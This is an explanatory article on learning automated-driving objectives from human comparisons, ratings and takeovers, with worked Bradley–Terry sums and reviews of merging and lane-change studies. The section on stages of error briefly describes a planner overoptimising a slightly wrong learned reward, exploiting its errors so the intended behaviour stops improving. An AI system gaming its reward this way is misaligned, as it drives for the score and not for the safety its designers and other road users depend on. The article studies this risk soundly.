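# Learning driving objectives from human feedback: the safety of learned rewards for merging and overtaking

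## Merging, overtaking and the idea of a learned driving objective

An automated vehicle must continually choose where to go next and how fast, so it needs a way to rank its options. Engineers have mostly written that ranking themselves, as a formula that adds points for progress and subtracts them for danger or discomfort. A newer approach learns the ranking from people's choices between two manoeuvres, their ratings, their recorded driving, and the moments when they take control from the vehicle. The method became well known through chatbots, whose developers use human comparisons of answers in much the same way.

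Merging onto a motorway and overtaking are hard cases for either approach. Both manoeuvres put a fast-moving car close to a line it should not cross, among drivers who react to what it does. The worst outcomes are also rare, so a set of human judgements may include very few of them.

### The two manoeuvres

A driver joining a motorway looks for a gap between two vehicles in the nearest lane, adjusts speed to arrive beside it at the pace of the traffic, and moves across before the merging lane runs out. Under the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, part of Britain's official rules for road users, the joining driver should give priority to traffic already on the motorway. The driver should also not cross solid white lines or use the hard shoulder, the strip at the road's edge for emergencies. (Britain drives on the left, so readers elsewhere should swap the sides.)

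Much of the difficulty of merging comes from not knowing whether the driver behind the gap will make room. In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) simulated a car merging just ahead of another, with the two on a collision course. The other driver yielded in half the trials and ignored the merging car in the rest. A system that always assumed the driver would yield had to brake hard in 65.2% of the trials where the driver did not. A system that estimated the driver's attitude from the other car's movements never had to brake hard, and neither did one that always assumed the driver would not yield. However, every trial was set up as a conflict, which favours the last system.

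*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists three phases of an overtake: moving to the passing lane, passing the vehicle ahead, and returning. On a motorway, traffic in the passing lane travels the same way, and one of the main dangers is a fast vehicle coming up from behind. On an ordinary two-way road, the passing lane is often the oncoming lane. Under the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, drivers should overtake there only when the road is clear enough ahead and there is a suitable gap to return to, and should not overtake on the approach to a bend or the brow of a hill. They should also leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and at least 2 metres when passing a pedestrian walking in the road. These clearances push the passing car further out, which leaves less room on its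 other side.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, point out that overtaking is usually unnecessary, whereas a merge often has to happen within a fixed stretch of road. This difference matters for safety because a cautious system can decline every doubtful overtake and lose only time, but if it declines every doubtful merge, it reaches the end of the lane without having merged.

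A *border* is a line the vehicle should not cross during the manoeuvre. Which lines count depends on the situation. If a driver may lawfully cross a broken centre line to overtake, the border is the far edge of the road instead of the centre line.

| Manoeuvre | Borders | Other road users at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | End of the merging lane; solid line before the merging section; hard shoulder or barrier | Drivers on either side of the gap; motorcyclists; people beside stopped vehicles on the shoulder |
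| Motorway overtake | Central barrier; hard shoulder on the return | Fast traffic from behind; the driver just passed, if the car cuts in |
| Overtake on a two-way road | Solid centre line, or the far road edge where crossing is lawful; near edge on the return | Oncoming drivers; cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders; the driver just passed |

### Terms, with two small sums

A *trajectory* is a vehicle's path and speed over a few seconds, recorded or planned. The *planner*, or policy, is the part of the driving system that chooses the next trajectory or action. A *reward function* assigns a score to each moment or trajectory, and engineers train or program the planner to score highly. A *learned reward* is a reward function that engineers fit to human feedback instead of writing it themselves.

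Many reward functions work from *features*, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its speed or its distance to the road edge. *QuickLAP* (2025), which learns from a person's physical corrections and spoken or written comments, used a simulated road where the relevant features included traffic cones, other cars, puddles and lane alignment. A property cannot change the reward unless the system measures it or infers it from its other inputs.

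*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 40 metres behind a lorry travelling at 22 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 8 metres each second, so the TTC is 5 seconds. At a gap of 16 metres, it is 2 seconds. If the car slows to the lorry's speed, the TTC becomes infinite even when they are only a few metres apart, which is one reason engineers rarely rely on TTC alone.

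The *border margin* is the smallest distance between the vehicle's body and the border during a manoeuvre. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 0.9 metres on each side. If it swings 0.6 metres towards the barrier for half a second during a merge, its border margin for the whole merge is 0.3 metres. A *close border approach* is a manoeuvre whose border margin falls below a stated safe value for its speed, whether or not the vehicle crosses the line. With an illustrative safe value of 0.5 metres, this merge would be a close border approach, even if the TTC to every other vehicle stayed comfortable throughout.

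### Why engineers want to learn the objective

Researchers have developed reward functions for driving largely by adding terms. These functions are used in reinforcement learning, in which a planner improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules.

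The simplest safety term subtracts a fixed penalty for a collision and is otherwise zero, so a near miss scores the same as passing at a safe distance. A more graded term uses TTC, with no penalty above a threshold and a penalty below it that can grow as 1 divided by the TTC. With a threshold of 4 seconds, the car and lorry above would incur no penalty at 5 seconds, a penalty of 0.5 at 2 seconds and a penalty of 1 at 1 second. Progress terms reward speed or distance covered, and some designers add a bonus for overtaking. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, though many of the reward functions in the review left comfort out.

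The designer then has to combine the terms, most often like this:

reward = *w*₁ × safety + *w*₂ × progress + *w*₃ × comfort + *w*₄ × traffic rules

How the car drives now depends on the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄. In their merging study, Kruse and colleagues deducted 1 point for each metre per second of deviation from the desired speed, 1 for each unit of acceleration or braking, and 100 for coming within 15 metres of the car behind. One time step inside that distance therefore carried the same penalty as ten steps at 10 metres per second below the desired speed. That balance may be about right, but it is hard to see how anyone would check it, and Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for striking such a balance.

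The right weights also change with the manoeuvre. In their 2019 simulations, Li and colleagues rewarded an overtaking car with 8 times its forward position minus its sideways position, so that it would return promptly from the left lane. For a car merging into the left lane, the reward was forward position plus 10 times sideways position. Moving left therefore lowered the reward when overtaking but raised it when merging. Neither this study nor the one by Kruse and colleagues gave the car a border margin. In one, lane changes happened in a single step, and in the other, the car was assumed to follow the curve of the merging lane.

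None of the work in the 2024 review adapted its reward to the driving context. The review also found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function beyond a manual list of eight sanity checks, although badly combined terms can make a planner behave in ways no designer wanted. The later survey by Li and colleagues reports that manually chosen weights still generalise poorly across tasks and cannot fully resolve conflicts between safety, efficiency, comfort and compliance.

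Courtesy is a clear example of why learning could help. The review gives it no category of its own. Most drivers can recognise a rude merge at once, but few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid one. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *MAVRL*, a method for combining several kinds of feedback, that people often find it easier to judge behaviour, or to step in, than to write a complete specification of what they want.

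Engineers can also simplify the hand-written reward instead of learning one, as in CaRL, a system described in the survey by Li and colleagues. CaRL mainly rewards completing the route, and infractions either end the training run or reduce the reward by a multiplier. Engineers who use a learned reward no longer pick each weight, but they still choose the scenes people see, the questions people answer, and often the features the reward can use.

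### From feedback to driving

Four kinds of feedback recur in this literature. In a *preference comparison*, a person picks the better of two trajectories in the same scene. In a *rating*, a person gives one trajectory a score. For example, in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, trained raters scored three five-second trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. In a *takeover*, a human driver takes control from the system, which marks the behaviour as unacceptable without necessarily showing what would have been best. *Demonstrations* are recordings of people driving. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from them, assuming that the behaviour was roughly optimal for that function.

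*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines a common pattern. Developers turn a limited amount of human feedback into a training objective, then use reinforcement learning to adjust an existing planner towards it while trying to preserve the planner's existing abilities. Some methods skip the separate reward function and train on the preferences directly. In methods that use one, a different error can enter when the reward is learned from feedback, when the planner is optimised for that reward, and when the planner is used for driving.

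A learned driving objective depends first on what people see and how well they judge it. Xu and colleagues searched millions of miles of driving for unusual scenes, yet on-ramp behaviour makes up only 1.7% of the resulting collection, or roughly 70 of its 4,021 segments. A rater may also not notice that a trajectory drawn on a screen passes 30 centimetres from a barrier instead of 60.

An algorithm then fits a reward function to the judgements, using a formula given in the next section, but several reward functions may fit equally well. In an example from *QuickLAP*, the car could avoid a cone only by driving through a puddle, which made it harder to infer whether the person preferred avoiding the cone to staying on a good surface.

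Once the reward is fixed, training adjusts the planner to maximise it. If the reward is slightly wrong somewhere, the planner may learn to exploit the error. *Overoptimisation* means raising a score so far that the behaviour it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

Errors can also arise at the final stage, when the planner drives the car. The simulator may have misrepresented how other drivers respond, the controller may not follow the planned path exactly, and small deviations may lead the car into situations that the training data hardly covered. Better work at a late stage does not repair an early mistake, so a planner that perfectly optimises a reward fitted to careless ratings will still drive the way careless raters like.

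### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

*Open-loop testing* scores a plan against a recorded scene, often by its distance from what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on the rest of the recording. *Closed-loop testing* carries out the plans in a simulator or on a road, so each action changes the planner's next input.

Suppose a planner aims 5 centimetres too far left every time it plans. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, so the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, each plan starts where the last one left the car, so after ten plans the car could be half a metre out of place. The recordings will contain few examples of humans driving from that position.

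*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to go from sensor data to a driving plan, gives this as the first structural reason why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop tests also tend to give a safe plan a low score just because it differs from the recorded one, and the other vehicles don't respond to the planner. Closed-loop simulation fixes much of this, but its results are only as reliable as the simulator. Closed-loop tests on real roads avoid that problem but don't allow controlled, repeatable comparisons.

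*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans on recorded scenes for safety, progress and comfort, with results on the closed-loop simulator benchmark Bench2Drive. For the eight methods with complete scores on both, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 where 1 would mean an identical order, but some methods changed places. NAVSIM's progress sub-score predicted closed-loop success much better (0.83) than its collision sub-score did (0.45). Planners that drove slowly to stay safe did well on the recorded scenes but lost points in closed loop for running out of time.

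That 0.45 is limited evidence, because it comes from a small sample of eight methods and predicts an overall driving score rather than a crash rate. Guan and colleagues also note that sub-scores can saturate. If nearly every method gets close to full marks for avoiding collisions, those marks are little help in telling which method is better.

A recording with an accurate map is enough to measure border margin, which is how close a planned trajectory comes to the road edge, because the edge does not react to anyone. But the planner has to drive the car before we can see what it does when its own earlier errors have already put the car half a metre nearer the edge.

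## How comparisons between manoeuvres become a reward function

To learn a reward from preference comparisons, researchers show people many pairs of short clips, record which clip they prefer in each pair, and fit the reward function that best explains those choices. Raters don't have to give a merge a numerical score, because the scores come from the fitted reward function.

### The Bradley–Terry model

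Call the two clips A and B. A reward function R gives each clip a total score, usually by adding up the rewards of its individual moments. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the two scores into the probability that a person chooses B:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

If the two clips have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers B is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if B scores 1 point higher and to 0.95 if B scores 3 points higher. The model therefore allows for mistakes and inconsistent choices, which are most likely when the scores are close.

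Fitting means adjusting R until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people actually made. The usual yardstick is the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = sum over all pairs of log P(chosen clip preferred to rejected clip)

This sum is always negative, and it gets closer to zero as the predictions improve. Many papers instead minimise the negative of this sum, which they call the cross-entropy loss. The formula is still used, for example in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), where annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two driving trajectories.

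The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 points to every clip's score would not change any prediction, so the answers can show that one merge is better than another but not that either is acceptable.

### One merge, worked through

Suppose a car is joining a motorway beside another car. In clip A it speeds up and merges ahead of the other car, and in clip B it slows down and merges behind it. The reward uses two features: progress, which increases as the car gets further, and closeness, which increases as it gets nearer to the other car. The starting weights are 2 for progress and −1.5 for closeness.

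| | Clip A (ahead) | Clip B (behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Closeness | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reward with the starting weights | 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 | 2 × 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.25 |
| Reward after one update | 0.82 | 1.13 |

B leads by 0.15, so the model gives it a probability of about 0.54, barely better than a coin toss. The rater picks B. The algorithm then takes one gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that raises the log-likelihood fastest:

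change in weight = step size × (1 − P(B)) × (feature in B − feature in A)

With a step size of 1, the progress weight changes by 0.46 × (0.7 − 1.0), or about −0.14, and falls to 1.86. The closeness weight changes by 0.46 × (0.1 − 0.6), or about −0.23, and falls to −1.73. Progress now adds slightly less to the reward, closeness subtracts slightly more, and P(B) rises to about 0.58. If the rater had picked A, the weights would have moved the other way and P(B) would have dropped to about 0.49.

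The factor 1 − P(B) measures how surprising the answer was. If the model had already given B a probability of 0.99, the same answer would hardly have changed the weights. Real training repeats this update over many answers, normally with a much smaller step size.

If we add a third feature for closeness to the barrier, and the car passes 30 centimetres from the barrier in both clips, the difference between the clips on that feature is zero. The update to the barrier weight is therefore 0.46 × 0 = 0, and a weight that started at zero would still be zero after a thousand such pairs. The rater may well think that both merges went much too near the barrier, but can't record that by choosing between A and B.

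### Noise, disagreement and mood

A probability of 0.54 could describe one person who wavers or a group in which 54 out of 100 people would rather go behind, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

Some researchers multiply the rewards by a number, often written β, that describes how reliably people pick the clip they value more. In a pilot study reported in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) estimated β at 1.6 when they asked people only which clip they preferred, and at 5.65 when they also asked why. With the 0.15-point lead in the merge above, these values would give probabilities of 0.56 and 0.70 that a person picks the clip with the higher reward. Part of the difference in β may come from the clips, because the pairs used when people were also asked why tended to differ in only a few features and so may have been easier to judge.

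People also change their minds for reasons that a single fixed reward cannot represent, so a model that uses one can only treat the change as noise. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis on learning from comparisons, gives the example of a car that merges aggressively in front of the user's. The user may accept slowing down the first time, but get annoyed and want to block the next driver who tries it.

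Bıyık's alternative has several reward functions and a rule for how a person moves between them. It learns from chains of questions, in which each new pair of clips continues from the clip the person just chose. In tests with people, it did not find significantly different reward functions within individual users. Users differed more clearly from one another. They largely agreed about speed and avoiding collisions, but varied widely in how much they cared about keeping to the lane centre and about distance from the road boundaries. A reward fitted to everyone's pooled answers would hide those differences, for example by giving distance from the road boundaries a single compromise weight.

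### Rewards built from hand-chosen features

The merge example used a *linear* reward, which is a weighted sum, like most hand-written rewards. Early work on driving comparisons typically used this form. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons partly because people find some behaviour, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, hard to demonstrate and even harder to score with a number.

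Basu and colleagues gave their simulated car seven features:

- closeness to the centre of the lane
- closeness to the edge of the road
- alignment with the direction of the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right-hand lane
- not driving backwards

A linear reward is easy to learn because it has only seven weights, and an engineer can read them and see, for example, whether the road-edge weight is near zero. However, people must choose the shape of each feature as well as the features themselves. In this list the road-edge feature shrinks exponentially as the car moves away from the edge, so any two clips that stay well clear of the edge have almost the same value for this feature. Choosing between them barely changes its weight, much as in the barrier example.

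### Choosing which pairs to show

Bıyık points out that a pairwise comparison provides at most one bit of information. Most provide much less. To make good use of people's time, researchers developed *active* methods, which choose each new pair based on the answers so far.

These methods usually keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible set of weights, instead of a single best guess. Suppose two candidates for the merge both give progress a weight of 2, but the cautious one gives closeness a weight of −1.5 and the relaxed one −0.5. At first the two are equally likely. The probability that the rater picks B is 0.54 under the cautious candidate and 0.41 under the relaxed one. If the rater picks B, the belief in the cautious candidate rises from 0.50 to only 0.57. Before the rater answers, the expected information from this question is about 0.01 bits, because the split between A and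 B is fairly even under both candidates.

A better question would involve a larger trade-off. If B gives up 0.5 of progress for 1.0 less closeness, the probability of choosing B is 0.62 under the cautious candidate and 0.38 under the relaxed one, and the expected information is about four times as high.

Sadigh and colleagues automated this choice. Their algorithm generated driving clips that obeyed the car's dynamics and picked the pair whose comparison was expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible reward functions. In simulated driving, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose which pairs to show or did not generate their own clips.

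However, the volume criterion can give its highest score to a question whose answer provides no information. For two possible answers, the version in Basu and colleagues' paper equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average predicted probability of B, so it peaks at 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. The better merge question reaches that peak, but so does a pair of identical clips. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, reports that later researchers found the volume criterion ill-posed and identified cases where it fails.

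Bıyık instead favours *mutual information*, the expected number of bits of information in the user's answer, which is zero when the clips are identical. Users in his experiments rated the resulting questions as significantly easier to answer, and in the driving task they saw fewer pairs they could not tell apart.

A pair of clips generated to be informative can still show absurd driving. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. In one clip the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and drives backwards. They preferred to build pairs from trajectories that were each optimal for a different plausible set of weights. Basu and colleagues built a pool of 7,000 questions in a similar way, after discarding reward functions that encouraged crashing, so raters saw few deliberately dangerous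 clips.

Basu and colleagues also tried to learn more from each comparison by asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. Ten students answered 20 comparisons with this extra question and 20 without it, and the researchers fitted one reward to each set of answers. In new test scenes, the students chose the trajectory from the reward learned with the extra question 74% of the time. The extra question seems worth asking, though the group was small and the study took place entirely in a simulator.

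Asking people to name a feature doesn't solve the problem in the barrier example. In the formula, the chance that a person names a feature depends on its weight multiplied by how much the feature differs between the clips. When the difference is zero, the weight doesn't affect the answer, so the answer provides no information about it. An active method will search for questions about the border while the border weight is uncertain, but only if the border is one of the features and some of the available clips differ in it.

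A system can also ask questions during the drive. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, simulated a car stuck behind slower traffic with no lane to its left, and had the system ask whether to slow down or to move right and try to overtake. It asked only when the expected benefit of an answer passed a threshold. With 22 people on a simulated highway, it needed about 8 questions on average, compared with 10 for a method that asked whenever its uncertainty was high. For people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their stated preference by 7.9%, compared with 14.7% under the other method. Myers and colleagues' method assumes that people can answer immediately, which they concede may be difficult in urban driving. A driver approaching the end of a merging lane also has little time to answer.

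### Learning a feature nobody wrote down

Katz and colleagues tried to compensate for features the designer had left out by training a small neural network to learn one additional feature from the comparisons.

Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 actively chosen pairs of clips, then a standard set of 75 pairs for testing. In every clip another car moved from the right lane into the middle one, and the driver chose how their own car should respond. The hand-coded features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. Training used 70 of each driver's first 100 answers, and selecting the best networks used the other 30.

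Adding the learned feature improved prediction accuracy on the test pairs by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The gains were largest for drivers whose preferences the hand-coded features described poorly, which suggests that the network was learning something real about those drivers' preferences.

The inputs still limited what the network could learn. One driver's learned feature sensibly took lower values near the other car and outside the lanes. But because the network received only the distance to the other car, the feature was the same whether that car was ahead or behind, which is the distinction that matters in the merge example. When the researchers added an input that showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, this driver turned out to prefer being in front. The extra input did not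 have the same effect for every driver.

For each driver, Katz and colleagues also searched 10,000 trajectories for the one that scored highest under that driver's learned reward. With the hand-coded features alone, nearly all the drivers got almost the same trajectory. One driver had chosen many clips of cars going backwards, and that driver's best trajectory began in reverse. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied more between drivers, and all of them stayed on the road and avoided a collision, except that of the driver for whom the feature had not improved accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single simulated scene in which the other car always moved in the same way.

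### Neural reward models and the lane-change study

A neural network can also replace the whole weighted sum. It takes the recorded states of a clip and produces a score, and training can use the same log-likelihood. The network can learn combinations that a linear reward would miss, such as a gap that is fine at low speed but alarming at high speed. However, it has no separate border weight for an engineer to read. Each update also changes many scores at once, including scores for situations that no rater has judged.

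In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to lane changing, a manoeuvre close to both merging and overtaking. They worked entirely in the traffic simulator SUMO.

The researchers first trained a planner with a hand-written reward. This reward deducted 10 points for a collision and 1 for each lane change, and added points for driving near the speed limit. The planner could change lane to the left or right, stay in lane, speed up or slow down. A separate car-following model helped prevent rear-end collisions. The researchers trained the planner with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the planner.

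The researchers then used this planner to generate 6,000 sets of lane-change clips, each 5 or 8 seconds long, and showed them in pairs to people who preferred either a conservative or an aggressive style. Raters could decline to choose, and the researchers left those pairs out of the training data. They tended to avoid labelling clips with abnormal lane changes or potential collisions, so the data contained the least information about the most dangerous clips.

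Wang and colleagues then trained the reward model, a small LSTM (a type of neural network for sequences), to sort clips into preferred and not preferred, a slight departure from comparing two scores directly. The model's inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, the motion and relative position of up to three vehicles ahead, and the number and average speed of vehicles in each lane. They did not include the position of the car just behind in the new lane or the distance to the edge of the road, so the reward cannot directly penalise cutting in front of someone or drifting towards a barrier.

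In the last step, the researchers retrained the planner with PPO, using the learned reward in place of the hand-written one. They froze all but the last two layers of the network so that the planner would keep its general driving ability. Replacing the old reward also removed its collision penalty, so safety then depended on behaviour retained from the original training, the car-following model, and whatever the raters' choices implied.

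The planners adopted the intended styles. Wang and colleagues ran each model 1,000 times in each scenario and counted how many lane changes began within 40 metres of the vehicle ahead.

| Scenario | Aggressive planner: lane changes within 40 m | Conservative planner: lane changes beyond 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a stationary vehicle | 49.1% more than the original planner | 6.7% more |
| Overtaking slower traffic | 27.4% more | 35.5% more |

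This is good evidence that human choices can steer a planner, but weak evidence about safety. The researchers took the 40-metre threshold from the ratings. Conservative raters preferred lane changes beyond it in more than 90% of cases, and aggressive raters preferred closer ones in more than 85%. The test therefore mostly checked whether the planner had learned the distance preference that separated the two groups.

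A fixed distance is also a poor guide to danger. In the second scenario, the automated car could travel at 80 to 120 km/h, while the other vehicles did at most 72 km/h. If the car is 40 metres behind a vehicle doing 72 km/h, the time to collision is 3 seconds at 120 km/h and 18 seconds at 80 km/h. The other vehicles never changed lane. Wang and colleagues reported neither a collision rate nor a border margin, and they named trials in real vehicles as future work.

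More recent neural models can use much richer input. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to pick the more reasonable of two trajectories in difficult scenes. In its test set, annotators preferred the human driver's trajectory in 91.7% of the pairs that involved a trade-off between lane-keeping and progress, but in only 60.4% of the pairs that differed in progress alone.

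Training required more labels than people had supplied, so the developers marked the human driver's trajectory as the winner in every lane-keeping pair and had the language model GPT-5 label the other pairs. If the training scenes resembled the test scenes, this rule mislabelled roughly one lane-keeping pair in twelve, always in the human driver's favour. Some of those errors could involve drivers who left their lane without good reason.

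Larger planners now often generate several candidate trajectories and learn which to favour. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator's scores for this, while *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses human takeovers, without explicit pairs to compare.

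## What raters, takeovers and recorded driving say about danger

A learned reward can reflect a danger only if people's feedback responds to it. Often it doesn't, because most dangerous driving ends without a crash. A car can pass 20 centimetres from a barrier a hundred times without touching it, and every clip shows it arriving safely. Whether feedback captures the risk depends on what the person could see and what they expected to happen next.

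### Raters have to imagine what could go wrong

The standard use of the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters compare only what happened in the two clips, not what could have happened or what might happen after the clips end. A rater who wants to account for either has to guess how well the car drives.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car choosing between a short road along the edge of a cliff and a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a car that will drive perfectly throughout, but a less capable car should take the longer one. If a rater wrongly assumes perfect driving and prefers the cliff road, training may produce a car that attempts that road and falls off.

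The same thing can happen in a merge. Suppose that passing close to a barrier saves time worth 1 point and that hitting the barrier loses 100 points. The close pass is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points on average for a planner that hits the barrier once in 1,000 attempts, but 1 − 2 = −1 point for one that hits it once in 50. A clip of a successful attempt looks the same for both planners.

Dandekar and colleagues replace each clip's total reward with the total *advantage* of its actions, which is how much better each action is than what the car would normally do in that situation. Advantage depends on how the rater expects the car to drive afterwards, so the formula includes that guess. They also prove that, in a simplified setting where raters answer without noise, if a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained planner loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in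 expected total reward. Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100 times the rater's error.

A test of the idea used a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, computer-generated raters, and an agent that sometimes moved at random. Raters who knew how often the agent moved at random usually produced better returns than raters who assumed perfect control. When the agent moved at random half the time, the raters who knew the rate produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for the others. But at a random rate of 10%, the raters who wrongly assumed perfect control did better, with 3.11 against 1.47.

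Real raters' beliefs also affected their answers. Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a video of a car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking a slower vehicle, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

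After attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Still, a developer who opens a rating session with a polished demonstration may lead raters to prefer bolder driving. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the car's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the latest version drives.

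### A safety rating may measure something else

People asked about a car's safety may also judge its general competence. In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students used a keyboard to move a pedestrian across a simulated road while an automated car approached. After each encounter they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering on a scale from −3 to 3. Their ratings determined which of 125 pre-trained versions of the car they met next.

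The median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten rounds, then levelled off. The feedback was therefore useful, although the automated cars remained on the unsafe side of the scale. Human-controlled cars had a median of 1.67, but the automated cars were only partly trained, so the comparison is hardly fair.

The students did not clearly judge speed on its own. They tended to give the lowest speed ratings to cars that did not head towards their destination, and the highest to cars that barely strayed from a direct path. Cars that steered erratically also got low ratings. Students who rated the car as safe did not tend to walk more confidently in front of it. If raters of merges behave similarly, a car that passes smoothly and predictably 30 centimetres from a barrier could get a good safety rating.

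Raters can also see the danger and still reward something other than reducing harm. *The Ethical Decision Head* covers 200 scenarios in which a crash is unavoidable and the planner must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. In one experiment, where the goal was to minimise pedestrian casualties, a planner trained with human preferences chose the correct action in 42.5% of test scenarios, while one trained without them peaked at 90.3%. According to the paper, the raters favoured self-sacrifice, or doing nothing, over redirecting harm, even when that would have reduced casualties.

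The study had only two raters, and the paper does not claim that its findings generalize. The planner trained on their preferences also never swerved left, although that was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored 50% on the full set. This behavior looks at least partly like a training failure, and the paper reports that the learned reward overfitted to noise in the preferences. The raters had also answered a different question, about which trajectory was more ethically appropriate. The result is a useful warning about what raters may reward, but it is weak evidence about ordinary merges, where the planner's main job is to avoid getting into such a situation.

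### People prefer a more cautious car than they think

Developers could instead copy the way each user drives, on the theory that people's own driving shows how much risk they accept. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, tested whether people want this. Participants first completed several driving tasks on a 9.6-mile simulated track. In a second session they compared three automated styles: their own, a more defensive one and a more aggressive one. They did not know one was theirs.

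Participants tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own, but believed they had picked their own. The style they thought was theirs was closely related to the one they preferred, but only weakly related to how they had actually driven.

A car that faithfully copied its owner would therefore tend to be bolder than the owner wants. This favours learning from comparisons, since a person's choice between clips can reveal a wish for caution that their own driving doesn't show. Developers should also be careful with a request such as "drive the way I do", because the person may have a more careful style than their own in mind.

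### How a takeover becomes a training signal

A person supervising an automated car gives feedback whenever they take control, and arguably also whenever they don't. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of feedback in a method called Expert Intervention Learning. The method treats every situation and action as good enough while the supervisor leaves the car alone. When the supervisor takes over, it treats the situation as bad and the supervisor's next actions as a nearly optimal way out of it. Training then adjusts the planner's estimates of how good each action is until they match these labels.

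The method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control, in tests that included a real robot. A planner can also learn about borders from takeovers. In one example from Spencer and colleagues, an expert takes over as a rally car starts to skid off the track. The planner should learn from this how to recover, and also that the middle of the track is much better than the edge.

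What the planner learns depends heavily on when the supervisor takes over. Suppose a car is 0.9 metres from a barrier and drifts towards it at 0.3 metres per second. The supervisor notices late and takes over 2 seconds after the drift began, when the car is 0.3 metres away. The method then labels those 2 seconds as good enough, even though the car was closer than the illustrative safe value of 0.5 metres for the last two-thirds of a second. Late takeovers like this would teach the planner that 0.4 metres is acceptable.

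A missing takeover is even more misleading. The method records it as approval, but the supervisor may have been watching the traffic behind, or may have decided that grabbing the wheel was riskier than waiting. After a successful takeover, nobody finds out whether the car would have recovered by itself. Supervisors may also intervene for reasons other than danger, for example because the car is too slow.

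### Extending a takeover into the near future

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tried to get the warning earlier by displaying where the car would go over the next second if it kept repeating its current action. A supervisor who sees the predicted path run into another vehicle or off the road can take over before the car gets there.

The method then turns that one takeover into several preference comparisons by assuming that the supervisor's action would also have been better than the planner's at the first few points along the predicted path. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these pairs, but replaces the reward with a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the planner gives each action, so no separate reward function is needed. The planner also learns to imitate what the supervisor did after taking over.

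The main design choice is how far ahead to extend the supervisor's action. Labels that stop too soon miss the riskiest positions, but the correction no longer fits if they extend too far. For example, a gentle turn of the wheel may be right 0.6 metres from a barrier but far too weak at 0.2 metres. In the driving simulator, Cai and colleagues got the best results with four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

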